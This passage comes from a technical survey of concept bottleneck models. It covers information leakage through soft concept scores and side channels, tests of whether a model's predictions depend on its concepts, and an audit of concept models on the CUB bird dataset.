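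When λ was above roughly 10, the models sometimes failed to learn the task. On one artificial dataset, only three of five training runs reached 90% accuracy with λ set to 10, 20 or 50. On another, leakage rose again at high λ, to well above its minimum. Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend using their leakage scores to find a suitable range of λ for each kind of model.

Accuracy figures are a poor substitute, as they showed by comparing pairs of models that were almost equally accurate on both concepts and labels. The last column here follows from their intervention score, the gap between a predictor trained on true concepts and the model's own predictor when it receives all the true concepts:

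| Data and type of score | λ | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Label accuracy with all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes, probabilities | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3D shapes, probabilities | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| 2D shapes, logits | 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 100% |
| 2D shapes, logits | 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 86% |
| Numerical data, probabilities | 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 100% |
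| Numerical data, logits | 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 70% |

Both models in the first pair predict every concept and label correctly, but replacing the concept scores in the lower-λ model with the true concept values makes two thirds of its labels wrong. The drops for logit models are harder to interpret because they may come partly from how researchers convert true values into logits.

Leakage also increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when Parisini and colleagues removed concepts that the task needed. At a high λ, the models with missing concepts lost accuracy, while at a low λ they stayed about as accurate as models with the full set. This would be expected if the scores were carrying information about the missing concepts.

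The other condition was a task predictor too simple for the task. With a linear predictor and a nonlinear task, leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons, and a high λ generally did not compensate. Restricting the predictor may stop it from reading a fine hidden code, but if it then cannot compute the label from the true concepts, joint training may distort the scores to make up for this. Parisini and colleagues suggest first training predictors of increasing complexity on the true concepts to check how well they can predict the label. If even a very flexible one does badly, they advise against using a concept model with that data unless developers can collect more concept labels.

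Parisini and colleagues also write that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones, citing Mahinpei and colleagues. The evidence is mixed, since sequential training leaked much less than joint training with a low λ in two other tests. In Ragkousis and Parbhoo's digit experiment, sequential training raised accuracy only seven points above the independent soft model's, while joint training with a λ of 1 raised it 50 points. Margeloiu and colleagues' single-concept x-ray models showed a similar gap.

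### Confining leakage to parts of a decision tree

Ragkousis and Parbhoo wanted users to see where a model relies on leakage, and did not try to remove it altogether. Their method first trains a decision tree on the true concepts, so that every branch is a yes-or-no question such as "is the breast red?" Each leaf holds a group of examples that these questions cannot usefully divide further.

The method then tries to extend each leaf with a smaller tree, which may also use the soft scores of the concepts already on the path to that leaf. Both trees must keep the same minimum number of examples per leaf, so an extension cannot succeed merely by making smaller groups. If a soft score can divide a group that the hard concept could not, it must carry extra information. The leakage of a split is the resulting reduction in uncertainty about the label:

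leakage ≈ H(y in the group) − weighted average of H(y in the two new groups)

In one example, the tree could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. An extension separated them by testing whether the probability of "solid breast pattern" was above 70%. A user can see from this rule that the model is using its uncertainty about the breast pattern, and can choose to stop at the original leaf.

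On a reduced digit task with only 6, 8 and 9, the original tree had 15 paths. Soft scores from sequential training extended three of them. On one of these paths, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 57.7%, with a leakage of 0.230 bits. With jointly trained scores, accuracy on the same path reached 80.7%, with a leakage of 0.968 bits. Measuring leakage on each path shows where it occurs much more precisely than an average over the whole model.

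The restriction reduces accuracy. On CUB with 45 concepts, the extended tree reached 47.4%, while a sequential tree that could use soft scores from the first question reached 55.6%. The tree without soft scores reached 46.5%. Ragkousis and Parbhoo also acknowledge that the merged trees become hard to read on large datasets.

### Penalising the information itself

The ordinary concept loss charges for the distance between a score and the true concept, which is why a fine code costs so little. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead charge for information. Their model, f-CBM, classifies text or pairs of images and texts. It uses joint training with an extra penalty for each concept:

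leakage loss = [(I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)) / H(y)]²

Squaring the difference also penalises scores that contain less information about the label than the true concept does. The penalty starts at zero and grows during training so that it does not interfere with concept learning early on.

They also replaced the linear task predictor with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a separate curve for each pair of concept and class and adds the results. People can still plot and inspect these curves, and the extra flexibility should reduce the need to distort the scores. On a set of news articles with photographs, the new predictor cut task leakage by 30% and the average concept error by about half, with almost no change in accuracy. The leakage loss reduced task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell from 98.18% to 97.97%.

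The comparison with independent training is less clear. On the news data, with the smaller of two base networks, f-CBM had lower leakage than the independent model (0.005 against 0.027) and slightly higher accuracy. On 15 species from CUB, with the larger network, it reached 85.3% accuracy against 72.3%, but its leakage was higher (0.045 against 0.025) and its concept error was more than three times as large. Part of the accuracy gain may come from f-CBM's more flexible predictor, since the independent model's was linear. When Moreau and colleagues corrected concepts on the news data, only f-CBM improved consistently. The independent model improved at first and then became slightly worse.

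A penalty on information should be as large for fine codes as for coarse ones, but the way f-CBM estimates information may keep it from penalizing fine codes. It smooths the scores over a width that depends on their spread and on the number of examples. For a thousand cuckoo photographs with scores near 0 and 1, that width would be about 0.13. The smoothing would erase the difference between 0.99 and 0.999, so the loss would not penalize a code that relies on it. A task predictor with similarly coarse curves could not use that code either, which may be why the method works as well as it does.

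### Why λ does not limit a side channel

In a model with a side channel z, the usual joint objective is

L_task(f(ĉ, z), y) + λ · L_concept(ĉ, c)

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains its side-channel model with an objective of this kind, in which λ multiplies only the concept term. That term contains neither z nor the task predictor f. Raising λ therefore increases the penalty for wrong concept scores but adds no penalty for ignoring correct ones.

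A cuckoo model that predicts the label from the tail, here through z, and scores every beak correctly is therefore optimal for every λ, as with an auxiliary concept head. A high λ may even encourage reliance on the side channel, because hiding the tail in the beak score adds 0.0019 · λ to the loss with the finer code, while storing it in z adds nothing.

Parisini and colleagues observed something similar in concept embedding models, where the vectors provide the second route. When they strengthened concept supervision, by raising λ and by replacing more scores with true values during training, concept accuracy improved and leakage in the visible scores fell, but the vectors used by the task predictor held more information about other concepts. Label accuracy correlated with the amount of information about the label in these vectors, but not with concept accuracy. A user would therefore see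 cleaner scores while the prediction still depended on information that the scores do not show.

An objective that makes the prediction depend on the concepts needs a term for how the task predictor responds to them. One candidate is an intervention loss, which measures label errors after the true concepts replace the predicted concept scores. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained side-channel models on CUB with and without this term. Without it, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average task loss, even though the models had been trained with a concept loss.

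## Tests of whether a prediction depends on the concept scores

No value of λ guarantees that a model uses its concepts, so developers have to check after training whether it does. Some tests only compare the concept scores with the predictions, while others change something inside the model and measure how the predictions change. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

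### Reconstructing the prediction

One test is to train a second predictor to guess the model's label from its concept scores alone. If the model computes the label only from its scores, a flexible enough second predictor will agree with it on almost every image. Poor agreement therefore shows that the model uses something else, unless the second predictor is too simple or has seen too few examples. Good agreement is much weaker evidence that the model uses only the scores.

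In the cuckoo model with an auxiliary concept head, the concept score depends only on the beak, and the label only on the tail. The two signals agree in 900 of the 1,000 photographs, so a second predictor that outputs "cuckoo" for every curved beak matches the model's label 90% of the time. But intervening on the beak score changes none of the labels. If the signals agreed in 99% of the photographs, this reconstruction would succeed 99% of the time, and the intervention would still change nothing. A model can therefore pass a test based on correlation even if its predictions don't depend on its concept scores, because the features it does use tend to occur together with the concepts.

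The completeness score has the same weakness if people treat it as a test of dependence. Havasi and colleagues define it as

completeness = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

The ratio reaches 1 when the concept set is complete. It is estimated by training a side-channel model and running it in two ways. For the denominator, the model computes the side channel from the image as usual, and for the numerator, a small network predicts the side channel from the concepts.

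Suppose the side channel contains the tail and the task predictor ignores the beak score. The small network can predict the tail from the beak with 90% accuracy, so the numerator is 0.53 bits. The denominator is 1 bit, so the completeness is 0.53 even though the beak score has no effect on any label.

Completeness is better suited to showing whether a concept set is sufficient without a side channel. Havasi and colleagues trained models on CUB with increasing numbers of concepts, and completeness reached 1 while accuracy from the true concepts was still rising. They explain that a true concept value, such as belly colour, can help identify a species even when the belly is hidden in the photograph.

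### The intervention curve

To draw an intervention curve, researchers replace concept scores with their true values one after another, recompute the label after each replacement, and plot accuracy against the number of concepts corrected. On x-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected the concepts in a fixed order chosen on separate data. On CUB, they corrected groups of related concepts in random order, since a person can report a wing's colour once instead of answering a separate question about each colour. They also left out concepts that the photograph did not show.

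A rising curve shows that the label responds to at least some of the scores. A falling curve suggests leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* gives a clear example, in which the task was to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes using concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". Three classes are tops and three are shoes, so the true concepts allow at most 60% accuracy. An ordinary bottleneck model reached 91.2%, but its accuracy fell to about 60% as the researchers corrected its concepts.

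A flat curve is harder to interpret, because replacing a score that was already right has no effect in any model. Three of the cuckoo models show the problem:

| Cuckoo model | Accuracy with its own scores | With true values | With opposite values | With scores from random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary concept head | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Strict bottleneck, accurate hard scores | 90% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
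| Strict bottleneck, leaking soft scores | 100% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Substituting true values identifies the leaking model but doesn't distinguish the first two. The auxiliary-head model has a flat curve because it never uses the beak score, and the second model has one because its beak scores were already correct. Substituting wrong values distinguishes them, because only the second model's predictions change.

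### Wrong and random values

If the label depends on the concepts, wrong concept values should reduce accuracy. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) argues that intervening with correct concept values is not enough of a test, and adds two more. One gives the task predictor the concept scores of a different image chosen at random, and the other keeps the concepts and randomises the side channel.

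They compared a bottleneck with four side-channel models. One had an unrestricted side channel. The other three used different methods to keep the side channel from repeating the concepts: a penalty on its correlation with them, whitening (which also removes linear correlations), and a penalty on its mutual information with them. The accuracies were:

| Data and model | Normal | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random side channel |
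|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, no side channel | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Birds, unrestricted | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Birds, correlation penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Birds, whitened | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Birds, information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |
| X-rays, no side channel | 69% | 96% | 39% | – |
| X-rays, unrestricted | 72% | 78% | 67% | 46% |
| X-rays, correlation penalty | 72% | 82% | 56% | 57% |
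| X-rays, whitened | 71% | 90% | 38% | 56% |
| X-rays, information penalty | 67% | 94% | 40% | 66% |

The unrestricted bird model passes the usual test, because giving it the correct concepts raises its accuracy by 14 points. But most of its decisions come from the side channel. It still identifies 75% of the birds when its concept scores describe a different bird, and only 4% when its side channel is random.

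A small influence from the concepts may be enough to produce both results. Suppose a photograph shows a black-billed cuckoo, and the side channel gives 5 points to the yellow-billed cuckoo, 4.5 to the black-billed cuckoo and 0 to the house sparrow. Suppose also that the concepts add 2 points to the species they match. Correct concepts raise the black-billed cuckoo to 6.5, so the model predicts the right species. A house sparrow's concepts raise the sparrow only to 2, so the model still predicts the yellow-billed cuckoo. Correct concepts usually support a species that the side channel already ranks highly, which makes their influence look larger than it is.

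The whitened bird model and the bird model with the information penalty both reach 96% with true concepts, so they would look equal on an intervention curve that ended there. With another bird's concepts, the whitened model still scores 60%, while the one with the penalty scores 19%. On the x-rays, the whitened model passes both tests, falling to 38% on the second, about the same as the bottleneck. But it loses 15 points when its side channel is random, while the model with the information penalty loses one.

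A large loss of accuracy from a random side channel can be appropriate when the concepts alone don't determine the label. In another task, the concept was one of 20 broad categories and the label was one of the five classes in that category, so the category alone allows only 20% accuracy. The accuracy of the model with the information penalty fell from 60% to 8% with another image's concepts and to 11% with a random side channel, so its predictions depended on both.

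Huang, Lai and Yue (2025), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, trained a bottleneck with a penalty that encourages the network's filters to form distinct groups. They plotted curves for both correct and incorrect concept values on birds, faces and animals. Incorrect values reduced the model's accuracy more than a CEM's, which they consider consistent with less bypassing of the concepts. But their model is a strict bottleneck, so its predictions cannot bypass the concept layer, and correct values improved its accuracy only nearly as much as they improved an ordinary bottleneck's. The contrast with the CEM probably comes from the CEM's vectors, not the new penalty. Each curve also comes from a single training run.

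Strong dependence on the concepts is a disadvantage when the person correcting them makes mistakes. *Measuring What Matters* compared perfect corrections with those of an imperfect expert in a decision task with pictures of robots. When every concept was open to correction, a bottleneck reached 97.3% with perfect corrections and 90.6% with the expert's, while a CEM reached 95.9% and 90.9%. The bottleneck gained more from correct values, but the expert's errors lowered its result by 6.7 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the CEM.

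### Removing concepts and removing random features

Ablation removes a concept's information instead of correcting its score. Researchers replace a score or an internal feature with an uninformative value, such as its average, and measure how much accuracy falls. They compare this drop with the drop from removing random features, the kind of control that Elazar and colleagues used with BERT. A model passes only if removing the concept reduces accuracy clearly more than removing random features does.

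Suppose the auxiliary-head cuckoo model has two shared features, one for the beak and one for the tail. Removing the beak feature doesn't change accuracy. The control removes one of the two features at random. Half the time it removes the tail feature, which lowers accuracy to 50%, so the control lowers accuracy by 25 points on average. The model correctly fails the test. But it wrongly passes if researchers use probes to delete the beak information, because this also deletes the correlated tail information.

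The control can also mislead in a model with a wide side channel. In the hybrid model with 28 labelled and 420 unlabelled units, removing 28 unlabelled units might have almost no effect if the others repeat the same information. The concepts would then look important by comparison, even if the side channel as a whole determined nearly every label. Researchers can avoid this by also disabling the entire side channel, as Debot and Marra do for the SIS. Overlapping concepts cause the opposite problem. If one of CUB's 112 concepts is missing, the model may still be able to identify the species from the rest, so removing concepts one at a time can make a strict bottleneck seem to hardly use them.

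*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* tests each route as a whole by shuffling all the concept scores among the test images, then separately shuffling the side-channel values, and measuring the accuracy lost each time. For its own side-channel model, CREAM, shuffling the concepts reduced accuracy on CUB by 72 points, and shuffling the side channel reduced it by one point. On the clothing pictures, the losses were 59 and 35 points, respectively.

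### Shares of the credit

Shuffling produces two separate losses, but developers may prefer a single number. Concept Channel Importance (CCI), proposed with CREAM, divides the credit for a model's performance between the concepts and the side channel. It uses SAGE values, which apply a game-theory method for sharing a joint payoff among players.

Write v(S) for the reduction in loss when the task predictor has the inputs S, compared with having none. With two players, each one's share is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds to the other:

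concept share = ½ · [v(ĉ) + v(ĉ,z) − v(z)]

side-channel share = ½ · [v(z) + v(ĉ,z) − v(ĉ)]

CCI = concept share / (concept share + side-channel share)

The CCI ranges from 0, where the concepts get no credit, to 1, where they get all of it. The designers recommend keeping it above 0.5 so that the concepts contribute more than the side channel. In their experiments, models with a higher CCI gained more accuracy from correct interventions.

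To calculate v(ĉ), researchers have to fill in the missing side channel, and the result depends on how they do it. In the earlier cuckoo model, the side channel holds the tail and the task predictor ignores the beak. The side channel alone removes all the uncertainty, so v(z) and v(ĉ,z) are both 1 bit. If the missing tail comes from a random photograph, the beak score doesn't help, so v(ĉ) and the CCI are both 0. If it comes from a random photograph of a bird with the same beak, the tail will be right 90% of the time. Averaging the model's predictions over such photographs gives a v(ĉ) of 0.53 bits and a CCI of about 0.27, although the model still ignores the beak.

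The second method, which gives credit for correlation, underlies the link between SAGE values and mutual information that CREAM's designers cite. But their calculation fills in missing values with stored values from the test set, so it should be closer to the first method.

Even a correctly calculated CCI is an average over the dataset. CREAM had a CCI of 0.80 on the clothing pictures, well above the threshold, yet shuffling its side channel reduced accuracy from about 92% to 57%. The concepts can narrow an item down to "tops", but the model needs the side channel to separate a shirt from a pullover, so the concepts only partly explain why it chose "shirt".

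### How interventions can mislead

An intervention may give the task predictor inputs unlike any in its training data. If the predictor was trained on scores such as 0.7 and 0.9, setting a score to 1 may have an unexpected effect. Flipping every concept can produce scores for a bird with several wing colours or none. Taking all the scores from another real image avoids these impossible combinations, but it pairs one bird's concept scores with another bird's side channel.

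*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) shows how much an intervention's effect depends on the values assigned to the concepts. It tested interventions only on CUB images for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. The interventions should have had no effect, but errors rose because the procedure followed a common practice of setting a concept to zero when the photograph does not show it. A black tern with hidden wings still has black wings, so setting "black wing" to zero gives the model evidence against the correct species.

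A model may also fail to respond to interventions for reasons unrelated to a bypass. *Measuring What Matters* tested a probabilistic concept model that replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". The model learns these vectors to match its concept detector, which did no better than chance on two of the three concepts that determined the label. The model predicted the same class for every robot, and interventions rarely changed this because the vectors held little useful information about the concepts.

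The effect of correcting concepts also depends on the form of the task predictor. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network in their x-ray models with a linear layer, accuracy before intervention stayed about the same but corrections helped less. They could not explain this. Unfamiliar inputs cannot be the whole reason, because it happened even with independent training, where the predictor had learned from true concept values. A flatter intervention curve therefore does not prove that a model relies less on its concepts.

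Interventions usually leave correlated features unchanged. For example, someone may correct "curved beak" without changing the score for beak length. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to interventions even when its side channel carries much of the task information. Correcting only some concepts can even do harm, which Verghese and colleagues study in detail.

Most intervention curves also assume that someone knows the true value of every concept. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) let people edit the concept values. Their edits often made the concepts more accurate, but label accuracy mostly did not improve. It fell for experts and for laypeople using an accurate model, and it rose or stayed the same for laypeople using an inaccurate model. Some participants seemed to try out values to see how the model would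 respond, so these results reflect exploration as well as attempts at correction.

Some tests examine the concept scores but not the label. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) altered regions of retinal photographs and trained a second model to predict how the concept scores would change. For one source of concepts, the second model explained 85% of the variation. This test helps show which parts of an image a score depends on, but an auxiliary head could do equally well on it without affecting any diagnosis. Zero leakage also does not show that concept scores are correct, since Schmalwasser and colleagues measured it in a model whose scores were unfaithful to the true concepts.

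The table below shows which failures each test can detect:

| Test | Unused auxiliary head | Reliance on a side channel | Leakage inside the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the scores | Not if the concepts correlate with the label | Only if the side channel adds information that the scores lack | No, because leaking scores make reconstruction easier |
| Completeness score | No | No, but it shows whether the concept set needs a side channel | No |
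| Correct interventions | Yes, if enough scores were wrong to begin with | Sometimes, but accuracy can rise despite heavy reliance | Yes, if accuracy falls and unfamiliar inputs are not the cause |
| Wrong or random concept values | Yes, because predictions stay the same | Yes, if accuracy stays high | No |
| Concept ablation against random ablation | Yes, if it removes only the concept | Partly, depending on the control | No |
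| Random or constant side channel, including SIS | Does not apply | Yes, though some reliance is necessary with incomplete concepts | No |
| Concept Channel Importance | Does not apply | Yes, on average over the dataset | No |
| Leakage scores | No | No | Yes, within the limits of each measure |

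## An audit of concept models on the CUB bird dataset

Saralajew and colleagues combined several such tests to find out where a CEM and a jointly trained strict bottleneck get their accuracy on CUB. After training on the usual labels, the CEM identified 76.9% of the birds correctly and the strict bottleneck identified 72.6%. These figures can mislead because the species prediction may depend on information that the concept scores do not show, or the scores may depend on the wrong parts of the photograph.

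### What the labels contain

For each photograph in CUB, a single crowd worker recorded which attributes were present and how certain they were. Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy, partly because the workers were not birding experts and one might call a belly red while another called it reddish-brown. They therefore switched to labels set by majority vote within each species, and kept the 112 concepts that the vote assigned to at least ten species.

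The per-image and class-level labels agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rises only to 84% for the labels that workers were most certain of, so worker uncertainty is not the main cause of the mismatch. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) measured 82.5% agreement in a separate check. Agreement on absent concepts inflates these figures, because most concepts are absent from most birds. For 17 of the attributes, *SUB* considered only species that have the attribute according to the class-level labels, and workers agreed with those labels 57.5% of the time.

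Some conflicts arise because a branch or the bird's pose hides a body part. But in nearly two thirds of all the conflicts, the worker saw an attribute that is marked absent in the class-level label. Majority voting produces such conflicts whenever a species varies. If only the males have a red breast and they appear in 40% of the photographs, majority voting marks the red breast as absent for every bird of the species.

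Saralajew and colleagues estimated how well the concepts predict the species by training three kinds of classifier on the true per-image labels. The best, a small neural network, classified the species correctly 37.5% of the time. Accuracy is much higher with class-level labels. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) gave the true class-level concepts to the task predictors of trained models, and every predictor was correct at least 98.2% of the time.

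Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the centre of a reference band rather than a ceiling, since an image may contain graded evidence that a yes-or-no label omits. Labelling errors also lower the figure. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), adding 10% noise to CUB's labels cut accuracy by 16.6%, and nearly all of the drop came from noise in the concept labels.

A network can average out some of these errors during training. On test images, the strict bottleneck trained on per-image labels matched 80.0% of those labels and 84.1% of the class-level labels, which it was not trained on. The workers' own labels matched 82% of the class-level labels. The network may have detected attributes that the workers missed, or it may have identified the species and output that species' typical attributes. The agreement figures are consistent with both explanations.

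### Perfect concept scores from the species alone

With class-level labels, a model can score 100% on concepts by recognising the species and looking up its concepts in a table of 200 species. Saralajew and colleagues expect a model that predicts only the concepts visible in each photograph to score about 82%, and they see much higher accuracy as a sign that a model infers concepts from the species. They are probably right about scores near 95%, but the exact threshold is doubtful because a careful observer would not repeat the workers' random mistakes.

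Bader and colleagues tested directly for this kind of lookup. They generated 38,400 realistic images of CUB species with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Strict bottleneck models got about 97% of the concepts right on ordinary CUB photographs, but they detected the new attribute in only 34% to 41% of the generated images and still predicted the old one in almost half. People detected the new attribute 94% of the time. Training on per-image labels made the models less likely to predict the old attribute, but also less likely to detect the new one (27% to 33%).

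### The three gaps

To find out whether predictions depend on more than the visible scores, Saralajew and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the species from the soft scores, from the rounded scores and, for the CEM, from its concept vectors. They then calculated three differences in accuracy:

bypass gap = model's own accuracy − accuracy from soft scores

encoding gap = accuracy from soft scores − accuracy from rounded scores

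embedding gap = accuracy from vectors − accuracy from soft scores

The results below are averages over three training runs, with the gaps calculated before rounding:

| | CEM, per-image labels | Bottleneck, per-image labels | CEM, class-level labels | Bottleneck, class-level labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 79.8% | 80.2% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Model's own species accuracy | 67.5% | 58.2% | 76.9% | 72.6% |
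| Probe on soft scores | 52.2% | 57.2% | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| Probe on rounded scores | 38.8% | 52.1% | 69.5% | 68.5% |
| Probe on vectors | 68.6% | – | 75.0% | – |
| Bypass gap | 15.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Encoding gap | 13.5 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Embedding gap | 16.3 | – | 5.3 | – |

With per-image labels, the CEM's scores alone predict the class far less accurately than the model does, and its vectors contain the missing information. This fits the CEM's design, since its task predictor uses the vectors rather than the scores. Saralajew and colleagues add that the probe on the vectors roughly matches the model's accuracy, so the probing method seems to work. But a linear probe that works on the vectors, which hold 16 numbers per concept or 1,792 in total, may still miss patterns in the 112 scores. A more flexible probe of the scores might narrow the bypass gap.

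The strict bottleneck also has a bypass gap, even though it has no pathway around the concepts. Saralajew and colleagues read the gap as a sign of some dependence on "non-concept pathways", but it must come from differences between the predictor and the probe. They point out one such difference, which is that the predictor learned together with the encoder, while they fitted the probe afterwards to the final scores. With per-image labels, the gap is 1.0, which is smaller than the variation between training runs.

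The bottleneck's gap is still a useful control because it shows how large a gap the method can produce without a bypass. With class-level labels, the gap is 3.6 points for the bottleneck and 7.2 for the CEM. With per-image labels, the gaps are 1.0 and 15.3 points, which is much stronger evidence that the CEM's predictions depend on information outside its scores.

Rounded scores can still identify a species' row in the table, so the tiny encoding gaps under class-level labels do not necessarily mean that the scores contain little hidden information. Saralajew and colleagues rounded the CEM's scores for each test image and found the species whose row differed from them in the fewest concepts. On average, this best match differed in only about 4 of the 112 concepts. It was the correct species for 70.5% of the images and the species the CEM predicted for 79.5%. For the other fifth, the concepts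 shown to the user fit another species better than the predicted one.

Another test gives a more favourable result. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained several bottleneck models separately, then combined the concept encoder of one with the task predictor of another. If each model's encoder and predictor had developed a private code, accuracy should have collapsed after the swap, as it did on artificial images when the concept loss had a low weight. On CUB, with a weight of 1, accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point. This makes a private code unlikely but does not rule out species lookup, because every encoder learned from the same 200 rows and would look up the same values.

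### How species information enters the scores

A strict bottleneck can therefore fail even without a bypass, if its scores describe the species more than the visible attributes. To find which design choices cause this, Saralajew and colleagues varied one model template. At each position in the image, the template computes a feature vector for each concept and compares its direction with that of a learned concept vector. The highest similarity across the image becomes the concept's score. A linear probe then predicts the species from the frozen scores alone, so no information can bypass them.

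They trained these versions on class-level labels:

| Network | Feature vectors | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | one per concept | concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| ResNet50 | shared | concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| BagNet-33 | one per concept | concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-33 | shared | concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| BagNet-33 | one per concept | concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |
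| BagNet-17 | one per concept | concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | one per concept | concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The largest effect came from the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a feature. It covers most or all of the photograph in ResNet50, but a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the image, in BagNet-33. Switching from ResNet50 to BagNet-33 lowered probe accuracy from 72% to 43%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ResNet50's scores comes from beyond a local patch.

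Part of the drop may have occurred because BagNet's scores describe the bird less well. Concept accuracy fell too, and a small patch cannot show the shape of a whole wing. The two networks also differ in more than their receptive fields. In experiments on artificial images, Raman and colleagues found that deeper networks were more sensitive to changes outside a concept's region, even when the receptive field stayed the same size.

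BagNet-33's 43% is close to the 37.5% reference, and Saralajew and colleagues take this to mean that its scores contain about as much species information as the annotated concepts do. But the network was trained on class-level labels, whose true values identify almost every species, while the reference comes from per-image labels. The same network trained on per-image labels reached only 25%.

Sharing one feature vector among all concepts reduced both accuracies, so Saralajew and colleagues regard separate vectors as necessary for good scores in this template. Sharing hurts because the template compares only directions, and a single vector can point towards both "brown wing" and "striped wing" only if the two concept vectors nearly coincide. Ordinary bottleneck models do not have this restriction, so the result does not show whether sharing features lets species information into their scores.

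In ordinary models, the length of the feature vector also affects the scores, and a long vector can raise many of them together. When Saralajew and colleagues removed the effect of length from a standard bottleneck model, species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. They interpret this as evidence that length carries information about species. But the template also ignores length, and its scores still gave 64.7% species accuracy with ResNet50 and a shared vector. Something else in the standard model's training may therefore have caused much of the drop.

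Adding the task loss to BagNet-33's training raised probe accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, as one would expect if label errors reshape the scores. One of the models that Bader and colleagues tested got 79.4% of CUB's concepts right, which is better than 70.6%, even though it almost never detected a new attribute, apparently because it answered "absent" to nearly everything. The jointly trained scores still carried some information about the concepts, with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.83 without the task loss.

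Saralajew and colleagues did not test every combination of these choices, so they present the results as evidence of where species information can enter, not as an exact measure of how much each choice contributes. They also warn against reading much into small differences in accuracy on CUB. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, for example, compares its own model's accuracy of 73.2% with 70.4% for an independent bottleneck and 69.9% for a sequential one. Differences of that size are weak evidence of how well a model uses its concepts, because the choice of network alone can change accuracy by 29 points.

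### Tail colours scored from the head

BagNet-33 makes it possible to trace each concept score to the patch that produced it. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether that patch lay near the body part named in the concept, using the part locations marked in CUB. The table shows how often the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the part, in images 224 pixels wide:

| Body part | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
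|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the network scored wing, body and tail concepts mostly from the head. Many species are easiest to recognise by the head, and because every bird of a species has the same concept labels, identifying the species is enough to predict them all. A small receptive field limits how much of the bird a score can depend on, but the network still learns to use the patch that best predicts the label.

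Per-image labels reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it. In a stricter test, the patch for a concept such as "white belly" had to be closer to the belly than to another part with the same attribute, such as a white throat. The network passed 57% of the time with per-image labels and 52% with class-level labels, compared with 50% for guessing. These tests include only concepts that were present, visible and correctly detected, so they do not cover false alarms.

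Standard models do badly on similar tests. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song et al., 2024) used heat maps to locate the evidence for each concept in bottleneck models built on eight networks. The evidence was in the right place only 12% to 26% of the time. In one photograph, removing the bird's head lowered the "grey forehead" score only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

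Localisation can improve with little loss of accuracy. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) assigns each concept to a named body part and trains the model to attend to that part. Marking the parts in about 27 training images, 0.5% of the total, was enough for most of the improvement, and species accuracy stayed within a point of the fully supervised version. However, the model takes its features from a vision transformer, which mixes information from the whole image into every patch, so a feature taken from the tail may contain information about the head.

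### Hiding the evidence

Heat maps and patch locations are indirect evidence, so Saralajew and colleagues also measured how much the concept score fell when they blurred the relevant body part, compared with blurring a random area. For BagNet-33 trained on class-level labels, whose scores range from −1 to 1, the score fell by 0.437, which was 0.355 more than with a random blur. It fell by 0.755 for head concepts and 0.135 for other concepts, which fits the finding that the network also uses the head to score concepts about other parts.

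The CEM's scores fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than with a random blur. Yet 19.4% of its species predictions changed. In those cases, a user would see a different species but almost the same score for the blurred part, with nothing to explain the change. Raman and colleagues had found similar insensitivity in a CEM trained on CUB. Covering the relevant part changed its scores by 0.035 on average, compared with 0.034 for an irrelevant part.

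Saralajew and colleagues caution against comparing 0.437 with 0.034, because the two models use different scales, networks and image crops. Probabilities near 1 also change little even when the logit changes a lot. For example, a fall in the logit from 6 to 3 lowers the probability by only 0.045. The 19.4% lacks a control, because they do not report the share of predictions that changed after a random blur. Blurring one part may also have altered the scores of other concepts. The changed predictions are therefore consistent with a bypass through the vectors but do not prove one.

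The audit tests whether a score depends on the evidence a person would inspect before correcting that score. This dependence is a precondition for interventions, which the audit does not include.

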